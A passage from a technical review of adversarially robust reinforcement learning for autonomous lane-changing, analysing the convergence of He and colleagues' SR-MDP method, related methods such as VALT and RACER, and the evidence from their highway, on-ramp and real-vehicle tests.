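He and colleagues treat $r+\gamma\beta J_\Delta$ as an augmented reward and conclude that the standard convergence proof applies. That proof compares two estimates of the action values and relies on the rewards cancelling. $J_o$ cancels because it depends only on the policy and the shift, but $J_d$ is an average of the action values being estimated, so it doesn't cancel.

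Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ for any state and action. After one update, the policy's average contributes a difference of at most $d$, and the dynamics term contributes at most $\alpha\beta d$. This also holds if the adversary picks a new worst action for each guess, since the minimum of a list changes by no more than its entries do. The discount factor multiplies both parts, so the new difference is at most

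$$\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)\,d.$$

If one guess is higher than the other by the same amount everywhere, the new difference is exactly this large. In a task that never ends, reliable convergence therefore requires

$$\alpha\beta<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

which is 0.0101 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.111 at $\gamma=0.9$. (The missing bracket in the printed training target would lower the limits slightly, to 0.01 and 0.1.)

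For example, when every step earns a reward of 1, there is no observation penalty and $\gamma=0.9$, all actions have the same value $q$, and each update replaces $q$ with $1+0.9(1+\alpha\beta)q$. The table starts at zero.

| Updates | $\alpha\beta=0$ | $\alpha\beta=0.05$ | $\alpha\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 17.1 | 574 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 27,485 |
| Limit | 10 | 18.2 | none |

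At $\alpha\beta=0.2$, the equation $q=1+1.08q$ has the solution $q=-12.5$, but this can't be the task's value because every reward is positive. The updates also move away from this solution.

A similar limit appears in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which replaces the minimisation in a robust MDP with a penalty. When only the rewards are uncertain, the penalty depends on the policy alone, as $J_o$ does, and the usual proof works. When the transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the values, as $J_d$ does, and the proof requires the radius of the uncertainty set to be below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or smaller still for some distance measures. Despite this limit, the penalty makes evaluating a policy much faster. On a grid of 25 cells, evaluation took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the minimisation.

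The condition limits the product $\alpha\beta$, so a large $\beta$ requires a small $\alpha$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0101 for $\beta=1$ and below 0.00101 for $\beta=10$. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ instead multiplies a common error by 1.485 at each update, or about 52-fold over ten updates.

The condition is looser when episodes can end, provided that the target leaves out all value after the end. If each step ends the drive with probability $e$, the factor becomes $\gamma(1-e)(1+\alpha\beta)$. With an average drive of 200 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit on $\alpha\beta$ rises from 0.0101 to 0.0152. If the drive has a fixed last step, the values are always finite, but they can still be too large to be useful. Over 200 steps with a reward of 1 each, the first action has a value of 87 without an adversary and about $5\times10^{15}$ with $\alpha\beta=0.2$.

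This probably helps little in the driving task. The flag in the replay buffer records only collisions, not the end of a drive at step 200, and none of the 15 numbers in the state measures elapsed time. The critics are therefore trained as if a drive without a collision never ends.

Slow target copies delay the divergence but don't prevent it. Suppose the copies move 0.5% of the way toward the critics at each update, the critics fit their targets exactly and the factor is 1.08. A shared error then grows by 0.04% per update, which compounds to about 55-fold over 10,000 updates.

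A good learning curve does not prove convergence either. An error that raises all action values equally leaves their order unchanged, so the car can drive well while its critics diverge. The driving gets worse once the values are so large that the networks can no longer represent the small differences between actions. He and colleagues' car learned to drive well, but without their $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ we cannot check whether their critics met the condition.

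The simplest remedy is to compute $\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)$ before training and lower $\alpha$ if the result is 1 or more. Writing the two return terms as a mixture whose weights sum to 1 removes the problem, because the factor is then $\gamma$ for any adversary probability.

### When improvement converges

The dynamics term doesn't depend on the policy once the action values are fixed, so it adds no further difficulty. If the designer drops $J_o$, choosing the highest-valued action in each state never lowers the value of any state, so the usual proof for policy iteration works whenever $\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)<1$. The adversary network doesn't need to learn $\Delta_d$, because taking the minimum of the critic's outputs gives the exact answer with very little computation.

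The observation term is harder. To show that improvement converges, He and colleagues cite three works on zero-sum games: a 1966 paper by Hoffman and Karp, a textbook, and the journal version of a theorem by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*. The game in that theorem has finitely many states and actions. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there, and both players always know the current state. One round of the algorithm has three steps:

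1. Work out the opponent's complete best reply to the current strategy.
2. Calculate the value of every state when both sides play these strategies.
3. In each state that the first player controls, switch to the action that looks best under those values.

The first player's value does not fall in any state from one round to the next. The opponent already plays the best possible reply, so only the first player can still improve. There are finitely many strategies and the algorithm never returns to a worse one, so it ends at the optimum. For a game with 10 states and 50 actions, it takes at most about 3,400 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 47,000 at $\gamma=0.99$.

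This argument does not hold for an SR-MDP. In the theorem, a player can change the action in one state without affecting the choices elsewhere. With $J_o$, such a change also alters the penalty in similar states, so improving one state can make another worse. The theorem also relies on best strategies that pick a fixed action in each state, whereas the best SR-MDP policy may have to randomise.

A small example shows how alternating best replies can go wrong. A car drives either fast or slow. Slow is better at a short gap, fast at a long gap, and the two are equally good at a medium gap. The adversary can disguise only the medium gap, making it look short or long.

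Suppose the adversary makes the medium gap look short. The car's best response is to drive slowly at medium gaps too, which brings $J_o$ to zero. The adversary then makes the medium gap look long, and because the car drives fast at long gaps, $J_o$ jumps to 1. The car responds by driving fast at medium gaps, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. Flipping a coin at medium gaps would keep $J_o$ at 0.31 against either shift, but neither best response leads to that policy.

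Smaller steps can help. When the policy is a table of action probabilities and the action values are fixed, the policy's objective under the worst shift is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. A method that finds the worst shift again before each small step can therefore reach the best compromise for those values. He and colleagues take small steps, but they update the adversary less often than the policy, whereas the theorem requires the adversary to respond fully before each policy change.

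Hoffman and Karp's result fits even less well. According to *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012), it applies to games scored by average reward per step and requires every state to remain reachable from every other, whatever the players do. A crash that ends the drive violates this requirement. The same paper credits the discounted version to Denardo in 1967.

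Finding the full best reply takes a lot of computation in general games, but skipping it can prevent convergence. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, discuss a method from 1969 that needs less computation. It updates both players together and then evaluates the resulting pair. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that this method does not always converge. It can fail because each update takes a maximum for one player and a minimum for the other, so the values needn't move steadily in one direction.

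Winnicki and Srikant repair the method by having both players plan $H$ steps ahead before each update. Their proof requires a large $H$. If each pair of strategies is fully evaluated, their condition gives 30 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and 529 for $\gamma=0.99$, the latter longer than a whole drive in the simulator. Both players in their setting also see the true state.

False observations make the problem harder still. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best attack on a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary MDP, which standard methods do efficiently. Finding the best defence, even approximately, is NP-hard if the attacker can change observations. If the attacker cannot, an efficient method can find the best memoryless defence in many cases.

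This hardness result concerns attacks that actually mislead the agent, so it doesn't prove that the SR-MDP's substitute penalty is equally hard to optimise. But it does mean that simple alternation can't efficiently solve the original problem in general, unless P = NP. Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial MDP may not have a memoryless policy that is best from every state, so the usual proof that policy iteration converges to such a policy doesn't apply.

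The remaining guarantees no longer hold with neural networks, because the critics only approximate the action values, the adversary only approximates its best reply, and the objective is no longer concave in the network weights. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such training unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs. The convergence of He and colleagues' full algorithm therefore has to be tested in each run.

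### Values that experience never corrects

Updating the unmasked policy $\pi$ can leave it with a preference for an action that the car never takes, as the toy car's blocked left change showed. Omitting the mask also distorts the critics' targets, because they then include extrapolated values of blocked actions, which the data in the replay buffer never correct.

Suppose the car is close behind a truck and the mask blocks accelerating. Each allowed action has a value of 50. Accelerating brings high reward on an open road, so the critics estimate its value at 80 here too. The actor then gives it a probability of 0.9, and the target for the preceding state uses an average of $0.9\times80+0.1\times50=77$, although the car can get only 50. This overvalues states that lead to the truck. Training may therefore steer the car towards states where the action with the highest estimated value is blocked.

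If the critics err in the other direction and estimate the value of accelerating at −40, the adversary puts its weight on that action. With $\alpha\beta=0.01$, the dynamics term falls from 0.5 to −0.4, which lowers the target by about 0.9. This is much less than the 27 points from the first error, because the convergence condition keeps $\alpha\beta$ small. Most of the harm therefore comes from the missing mask in the policy's average.

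The repair is to mask both players. The actor and critic losses use $\pi_s$ in place of $\pi$, and the adversary's softmax becomes

$$\Delta_d=\text{softmax}(x_d+M_s),$$

where $x_d$ is the adversary's list of five scores. The critic's target is then

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_s(a'|s')\,\hat Q_{\min}(s',a')+\beta J_\Delta\big(s',\pi_s,\hat Q_{\min},\Delta\big)\Big].$$

Blocked actions now have zero weight in every average, so their values no longer matter. The algorithm can recompute the mask from each stored state without extra driving, and the convergence condition stays the same.

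False distances can also change the mask, but the mask is a fixed rule, so the actor can't learn to compensate for those changes. For the training penalty, it makes sense to apply the true state's mask to both sets of action probabilities, so that $J_o$ measures only what the actor can change. If the real system would calculate the mask from the same faulty readings, tests should let the shift change the mask too.

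### One critic for both players

An observation adversary that plans ahead usually needs its own training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the adversary against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed adversary. This roughly doubles the amount of interaction with the environment. It also makes old data hard to reuse, because each adversary learns from the behaviour of one policy, which soon changes.

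He and colleagues avoid the extra driving by never applying their perturbations to the car, but this means their adversary doesn't observe what a series of false readings would lead to. Searching for the reading that leads to the lowest action value would take little computation, but Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* that action values learned without perturbations capture the effect of only one false reading. To include the effects of later ones, the critic has to learn values that assume the attack continues.

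In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) show how to do this with a single critic and no extra interaction. Their method, VALT (virtual alternative training), doesn't need a separate critic for the adversary because, in a zero-sum game, the adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed.

VALT starts from a prior distribution $p$ over false readings, such as all readings within the allowed limit with equal probability. The adversary may depart from $p$ but pays a price for doing so. Let $V(s,\hat s)$ be the agent's expected action value in true state $s$ when it sees $\hat s$. In one version of VALT, the adversary's best distribution is

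$$\nu(\hat s|s)\propto p(\hat s|s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\tau},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the price. If two readings are equally likely under $p$ and lead to values of 10 and 8, the adversary picks the worse one with probability 0.88 at $\tau=1$ and 0.55 at $\tau=10$. A very low temperature gives the worst case, and a very high one gives random noise.

The critic's update replaces the value of the next state with its value under this softened attack:

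$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim p}\,e^{-V(s',\hat s)/\tau}\Big].$$

This leaves out a bonus for random behaviour that the method inherits from soft actor-critic. The penalty applies to the adversary's choice of readings and does not add a second $Q$ term, so adding a constant to every action value adds exactly $\gamma$ times that constant to the result. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, so there is no limit like the one on $\alpha\beta$.

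They tested two versions on four simulated robots. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate the distribution above. With a fixed probability, VALT-EPS uses the worst reading that a gradient search can find, and otherwise it uses a random reading. The table gives the median trained agent's lowest average score across eight attacks. All methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), and the alternating method also trains a separate adversary with PPO.

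| Robot | Ordinary SAC | With policy-change penalty | Alternating training | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

A version of VALT came first on three of the four robots, although its lead on Hopper was negligible. VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million steps, and the alternating method needed 5 to 10 million more. On Walker2d, the simple policy-change penalty, which resembles $J_o$, did better than both versions of VALT. On Ant, an older method with the same kind of penalty scored 3,196, but it used 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for VALT.

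Robust training greatly lowered scores on HalfCheetah when there was no attack. Ordinary SAC scored 10,985, while VALT-EPS scored 6,027. The drop was almost as large for the agent with the policy-change penalty.

The alternating method's poor results are a reason for caution when adding a planning adversary to an SR-MDP. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the method has trouble finding the sharp balance point between two learning players, and that softening the adversary makes the balance easier to reach. They also report that training on Ant broke down when VALT-SOFT collected all its data under attack, because the agent became too pessimistic. An even mix of attacked and clean steps generally worked well.

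VALT could replace $J_o$ in an SR-MDP without additional driving. With five discrete actions, $V(s,\hat s)$ is the average of five critic outputs. However, the objective would change, because the policy would maximise its return under false readings instead of being penalised for reacting to them. Nakanishi and colleagues tested only continuous actions, so the benefit for the driving task is plausible but unproven.

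### Weaker attacks and closer critics

Wu and colleagues address two other causes of unstable training with their method, RACER. They study adversaries that push a simulated robot while it moves. If the pushes are too strong, the robot spends most of its training on the ground, where it learns little about walking.

RACER weakens the adversary when the robot is already in trouble. A risk score $R(s)$ rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops too low, and the adversary's reward becomes

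$$r_a=-\big(r_p+R(s)\big),$$

where $r_p$ is the robot's reward. Pushing the robot further into danger now costs the adversary something. In the Walker-Run task, this gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening attacks in risky states made training much worse. The robot's own reward doesn't contain $R(s)$, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the theorems on zero-sum games no longer apply.

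The second cause is disagreement between the two critics. Taking the lower estimate is a standard guard against overestimation, but the more the critics disagree, the further the minimum falls below their average. If they estimate 9 and 11, it is 1 below, and if they estimate 5 and 15, it is 5 below. Attacks tend to widen the gap, and each target carries the resulting bias back to the preceding state. At $\gamma=0.99$, a bias of 0.1 at every step can add up to about 10. The SR-MDP has the same weakness because its critics also use the lower estimate, and $J_d$ adds a search for the lowest action value.

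RACER adds a penalty on the gap to the critics' loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size and $\delta$ is a small constant. Wu and colleagues divide by $S$ to make the penalty less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. This seems to have the opposite effect. If rewards grow tenfold, the critics' ordinary squared error grows a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, so $\lambda$ would have to be ten times larger to have the same influence. Without the division by $S$, both would grow a hundredfold.

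For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained robot and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five training runs. RARL is the classic method of this kind, and RACER builds on QARL.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
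| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean in every task, but with only five runs and such large spreads, the differences could be partly chance. In the tests of $\lambda$, both $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ improved the results in all four tasks compared with no penalty, but the value in between, $10^{-3}$, made them worse in all four. This pattern is hard to explain except by variation between runs.

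The critic penalty would be easy to try in an SR-MDP, which already has two critics. The risk score is less useful there, because the SR-MDP's perturbations can't push the car into bad states during training. If a designer applied false readings to the car, weakening these attacks near a collision would make early training steadier. It would also give the car less practice in the situations where a wrong action causes a crash, so the attacks should return to full strength before training ends.

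### Symptoms and likely causes

Most of these problems are visible in quantities that the training program already calculates. The first row assumes that no reward exceeds 1.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action values keep rising, or exceed $1/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha\beta))$ | $\alpha\beta$ is at or near its limit | Lower $\alpha$, or use mixture weights that add up to 1 |
| The critics drift apart, and their values fall below the measured sum of rewards and $\beta$ terms | Taking the lower estimate biases the targets | Record the gap between the critics and try a penalty on it |
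| The unmasked policy prefers an action that the mask blocks | The actor and critic updates leave out the mask | Mask the policy and the adversary in every loss |
| $J_o$ rises and falls in a regular cycle while the adversary switches between the same few shifts | The policy and the adversary are chasing each other | Take smaller policy steps, and update the adversary more often or train against several shifts at once |
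| $J_o$ is near zero in training but large against a newly trained adversary | The training adversary is too weak or out of date | Give the adversary more updates and restart its search from several points |
| Returns collapse soon after attacks on the car begin, and the buffer fills with failures | The attacks are too strong for the current policy | Mix clean and attacked steps, and strengthen the attacks gradually |
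| Runs with the same settings end with very different policies | Training settles at different stopping points | Compare several runs before changing $\beta$, and start from a policy that already drives well |

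## Testing the policy: what the driving experiments show

No convergence theorem covers the full SR-MDP algorithm, so the evidence for it comes from tests. He et al. tested it on a simulated highway, at a simulated on-ramp and on a small real vehicle. Their car never crashed on the simulated highway, and attacks on its observations hardly changed its policy. But as they describe the comparison, only their car had a safety mask, so the tests can't separate the effect of the max-min objective from that of the mask.

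### The highway

He and colleagues trained five policies with each method, each from a different random seed, for 400 episodes of up to 200 one-second steps. During training, a new vehicle entered the road with probability 0.12 each second, which they call normal density. They tested the policies at that probability and at 0.06 and 0.24, with and without a trained adversary that shifted the car's observations.

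The experiments also tested four other methods. D3QN learns the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value. PPO and SAC learn a policy in the ordinary way. OARL, the group's earlier lane-change method, limits how much a false observation can change the policy.

The table gives the average return and the percentage of drives that ended in a crash. The percentages are based on the assumption that the published collision counts are averages per batch of ten drives, which fits the reported spreads. Under that assumption, each entry covers 500 drives.

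| Method | Low density | Low, attacked | Normal density | Normal, attacked | High density | High, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 151.6 / 7% | 34.9 / 37% | 148.7 / 10% | 17.2 / 47% | 100.8 / 28% | 2.3 / 62% |
| PPO | 179.0 / 9% | 59.9 / 79% | 169.7 / 13% | 31.2 / 90% | 122.2 / 42% | 6.5 / 99% |
| SAC | 174.4 / 0.6% | 128.6 / 13% | 164.9 / 3% | 81.2 / 41% | 143.6 / 7% | 29.2 / 64% |
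| OARL | 190.5 / 0.2% | 187.1 / 2% | 178.4 / 7% | 179.5 / 7% | 158.2 / 22% | 164.0 / 16% |
| SR-MDP | 189.9 / 0% | 186.0 / 0% | 181.9 / 0% | 175.3 / 0% | 180.1 / 0% | 178.7 / 0% |

The SR-MDP car's clearest advantage is at high density, which was not part of its training. Under attack at that density, its return was 178.7, compared with 164.0 for OARL and 29.2 for SAC. OARL had the higher return in three of the six conditions, by at most about 4 points: low density with and without attacks, and normal density under attack.

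There were no crashes in 3,000 drives. If the drives were independent, the crash rate is below about 0.1% per drive with 95% confidence, which at the car's average speed is less than one crash in roughly 6,000 km. This limit applies only to these five policies in this simulated traffic, and a sixth training run could produce a worse policy.

The D3QN figures are not quite consistent. A car that stands still for 200 steps earns 74, so if 38% of the drives under attack at high density ended without a crash, the average return should be at least 28, but the reported figure is 2.3. Either some drives ended early for another reason, or the reported return is not a plain sum of the rewards.

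### Where the lead comes from

OARL drives slightly faster than the SR-MDP car at high density. At its average speed of 32.0 m/s under attack, a complete drive would earn a reward of about 183, ignoring the small penalty for lane changes, compared with the SR-MDP's 178.7. OARL's actual reward is lower than the SR-MDP's because 16% of its drives end in a crash.

The mask is meant to prevent crashes, so adding it to OARL, and perhaps to SAC when there is no attack, might close most of the gap. He and colleagues credit the mask with the SR-MDP car's faster learning and fewer collisions during training. They report no run of their method without the mask, no run of another method with it, and no run with a different $\beta$. The zero in the bottom row is therefore a result for the whole method, and the mask alone may account for it, especially in simulated traffic where the other drivers follow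 a standard model and behave predictably.

It is also possible that the mask alone would not have been enough. As the section on safety explained, the mask never forces the car to brake, so the learned policy must have responded correctly when the gap ahead was too short. It is unknown how much the adversarial term contributed to this.

### An attack that sometimes helps

At high density, the attack raised OARL's return from 158.2 to 164.0 and reduced its crashes from 109 to 79 in 500 drives. At normal density, its return also rose slightly. A worst-case attacker would never raise OARL's return, because it could always leave the observations unchanged.

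Performance can improve under this attack because the adversary picks its observation shifts to change the policy, not to lower the return. OARL's average policy change at high density was about 0.001, so the shifts may have had little real effect, and part of the improvement may be chance. Either way, performing well under this attack is weak evidence of robustness.

He and colleagues also don't say whether each method faced an adversary trained against it. D3QN, PPO and SAC have no adversary of their own. If all the cars faced the SR-MDP's adversary, the attacks on the other cars may have been weaker than those from an adversary trained against them, and the SR-MDP car would have faced the same adversary it had trained with.

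The tests include no dynamics attack. As evidence of robustness to changes in the environment, He and colleagues report a "mean square deviation" of returns, which is 7.5 for the SR-MDP, 12.7 for OARL and 39.6 for SAC. These figures are plain averages of the six standard deviations in their results. They measure how much returns vary within a condition, so a policy that fails consistently can still score well. Under attack at high density, PPO crashed in 99% of its drives but had a standard deviation of 4.6, lower than the SR-MDP's 7.6.

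Comparing average returns between conditions is more informative. The SR-MDP's averages vary by 15 points and OARL's by 32, so the SR-MDP still does better. But traffic density is the only part of the environment that changes. Testing the dynamics would also require making other drivers brake harder, making the road slippery or delaying the car's own controls.

### The on-ramp and the real vehicle

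For the on-ramp test, He and colleagues took the policies trained on the highway and ran them in dense traffic without further training. A merge counted as a success if the car fully entered the main lane and did not collide during the episode.

| Method | Return | Return, attacked | Successful merges | Successful merges, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 128.0 | 97.2 | 98% | 87% |
| PPO | 122.8 | 75.4 | 98% | 91% |
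| SAC | 115.5 | 98.0 | 96% | 94% |
| OARL | 123.6 | 123.1 | 100% | 99% |
| SR-MDP | 149.7 | 149.6 | 100% | 100% |

Success rates hardly separate the two robust methods. The SR-MDP car earned more because it was faster, averaging 24 m/s to OARL's 17. This is good evidence that the policy works on a road layout it never trained on, and it is harder to credit to the mask, which only removes actions and can't make a car hurry. (The mask may still have shaped the policy during training, by letting the car practise at high speed without crashing.)

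The real vehicle was a Hunter, a low-speed wheeled robot, driving in an empty space of 8 by 8 metres. It made 30 decisions per second for five seconds, and the attack began halfway through. Without an attack, every policy drove straight. Under attack, none of the SR-MDP policies turned, while all five D3QN policies, all five SAC policies, four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies did.

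With no other vehicles around, the mask should have had nothing to block, so this test may give the clearest evidence for the training method itself. That evidence is limited because the difference from OARL is one policy out of five, and a collision with another vehicle was impossible. A policy that always accelerated, whatever it observed, would also have passed.

### A policy that is almost certain

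He and colleagues measure robustness with the observation term $J_o$. In the highway tests, its average for the SR-MDP was between $4\times10^{-13}$ and $4\times10^{-12}$, about a billionth of OARL's average. Their data from the real vehicle show why these values are so small.

| Action | Probability without attack | Probability under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | practically 100% | practically 100% | none |
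| Keep speed | $2.5\times10^{-12}$% | $2.1\times10^{-7}$% | 84,000-fold |
| Brake | $5.6\times10^{-13}$% | $6.5\times10^{-8}$% | 116,000-fold |
| Turn right | $4.0\times10^{-13}$% | $6.8\times10^{-8}$% | 172,000-fold |
| Turn left | $1.7\times10^{-13}$% | $3.5\times10^{-8}$% | 199,000-fold |

The policy is saturated: it gives one action nearly all the probability. The attack made every other action about 100,000 times more likely, but none became likely enough to matter. The effect is clearer in the network's raw scores, where the attack cut accelerating's lead over keeping speed from 31.3 to 20.0, a drop of more than a third. If the effect grew in proportion to the shift, a shift nearly three times as large would give the two actions equal scores.

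This is a real margin of safety against the attack in the test, but $J_o$ stays close to zero until the lead is almost gone, so it doesn't show how much margin remains. $J_o$ can also understate a change in the decision. On the same vehicle, the attack switched D3QN's preferred action from accelerating to turning right, but the divergence between D3QN's two sets of probabilities is only about 0.08 out of a possible 1. He and colleagues obtained these probabilities by applying a softmax to D3QN's action values.

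An attack that seems harmless to the policy can still matter when the mask removes the most probable action. If the mask removed accelerating in the state shown above, the softmax would rescale the four tiny remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The car would then turn with probability 16% without the attack and 27% under attack. The divergence between these masked policies is about 0.017, roughly nine million times the unmasked figure.

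Something like this may have happened on the highway. Under attack, the SR-MDP's return fell by 3.9 points at low density, 6.6 at normal density and 1.4 at high density, and its average speed fell at all three. Random traffic may explain part of the drop. The mask is another plausible cause, if it calculates its minimum distances from the shifted observations and blocks accelerating when the road is clear. A divergence of $4\times10^{-12}$ can't be the cause, since it would alter at most about one action in 2,000 drives.

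The highway figures would even be consistent with a policy that accelerates almost regardless of what it observes and relies on the mask for everything else. Such a policy would have a $J_o$ close to zero, and the previous section described how training could produce one. The on-ramp result counts somewhat against this explanation, since merging takes more than accelerating. Testing the trained policies with the mask switched off would settle the question without new training.

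### Attacks that find no slope

Many attacks calculate the slope, or gradient, of an objective with respect to each observed quantity, then shift the observation in the direction that does the most damage. When a policy is saturated, the slope of $J_o$ is almost zero in every direction. A shift that cut the leading action's margin by 1 would nearly triple $J_o$, but only from $4\times10^{-12}$ to about $10^{-11}$.

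Once the policy saturates, the SR-MDP's own adversary network learns almost entirely from $J_d$, which is unrelated to observations. The adversary's observation shifts, the only part of it that the tests use, may therefore have stopped improving early in training.

Researchers on image classifiers call this problem gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients, which attackers could get around. One warning sign, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), is that attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them. However, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues constructed a defence that passed a popular list of five checks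 even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masked gradients.

A simple remedy is to attack the raw scores. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) did this for a group of classifiers whose softmax might have hidden the gradients, and kept doubling the number of search steps until accuracy stopped falling. For the driving policy, the attacker would solve

$$\min_{|\Delta_o|\le\eta_1}\Big[z_{a^*}(s+\Delta_o)-\max_{b\ne a^*}z_b(s+\Delta_o)\Big],$$

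where $z_b$ is the score of action $b$ and $a^*$ is the policy's preferred action at the true state. A negative result means that the attack has changed the preferred action. With the mask's entries added to the scores, the same search also covers the masked policy. A second search without gradients would be a useful check, and the group already has one: its earlier lane-change method found perturbations by Bayesian optimisation.

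Saturation isn't a defect in itself, because a designer wants a policy that is certain of the right action under every allowed shift. But the tests so far can't distinguish such a policy from one whose weaknesses are hard to find.

### Attackers trained for each policy

Even a perfect one-step search misses attacks that build up over time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that attacks borrowed from image classification treat each step as independent. The paper instead uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose which observed quantities to disturb and by how much.

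The alternating training described in the previous section uses attackers of this kind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reported in 2021 that policies trained this way withstood several kinds of strong attack.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained policies in this way and tested each against 2,328 learned attackers. On the HalfCheetah robot, the return fell from 5,401 without an attack to 343 under the worst attacker, which was the same type as the adversary used in training. On Walker2d, it fell from 6,132 to 222. They left out the policy-change penalty that earlier work often added, which may partly explain the less favourable results.

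The large number of attackers matters because a learned attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings against six defences and found that the strongest 5% for each defence overlapped little. An attacker tuned against one policy may therefore be weak against another, and a policy can look robust only because nobody tuned the attacker for it. Previous studies used between 30 and about 200 attackers, and He and colleagues describe only their trained adversary models.

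Average returns can also be misleading. Andam and colleagues compared five policies under the 432 attacks. The policy with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while another policy never did. They recommend reporting the minimum return and the average return over the worst few percent of attackers. The percentage chosen can change the ranking. On Walker2d, their own method had a higher average than the simple policy-change penalty over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but the penalty did better over larger shares.

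Faulty or incomplete code is another problem. Andam and colleagues found an error in the code for the policy-change penalty that later projects had copied, and found that the code for some published methods omitted parts of those methods. *RoAd-RL* (2026) also describes testing in this field as fragmented, and offers a shared set of attacks and defences. A new comparison with the SR-MDP would benefit from such shared code, particularly because the published article omits the SR-MDP's settings.

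### Attacks of different strengths

The SR-MDP has a single limit $\eta_1$ on the size of its observation shifts. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust only near that strength, and did worse against both much stronger and much weaker attacks.

Their alternative adapts the strength to the situation. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the best achievable action value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still reach at least

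$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nom}}-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

This $\alpha$ is not the SR-MDP's mixing weight. If the two values are 100 and 20, an attack with $\alpha=0.6$ must still allow the car to reach a value of 68. The attacker may distort the observations heavily on an open road, because a good driver can recover. It must distort them less in a tight merge, where a strong attack could make the task impossible, and the car would then learn nothing.

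In practice, Schott and colleagues don't know the best achievable values. They train a critic to predict the return of a recent copy of the policy at each attack strength, and use the largest strength at which the predicted return meets the target as a guide. They vary the actual strength around it so that the critic also trains on weaker and stronger attacks.

The method was tested on HalfCheetah. Training started from an ordinarily trained policy and continued for 30 million steps, with three seeds and 20 test episodes at each evaluation. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. The policy trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ had a higher return than those trained at fixed or random attack strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. The experiments cover only one robot and only attacks on observations.

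The finding about fixed strengths suggests testing a policy across a range of attack strengths. A plot of return against attack strength would reveal a policy that is robust only near its training limit, which a test at one strength would miss. Reward-preserving attacks could also help explain a failure. If the car crashes although the attack left a good outcome within reach, the fault lies in the policy, but if no policy could have coped, the car needs a better sensor. Because these attacks are deliberately milder, they should not replace the strongest attacks in a safety test.

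### Certified lower bounds

Even if a policy withstands every attacker it is tested against, a stronger attacker may exist. A certificate avoids this problem by giving a proven lower bound on the return under every attack within some limit. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed how to get such a bound by adding random noise to the policy's observations. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's shift, the noisy observations look almost the same with and without the attack, so the return can't change much.

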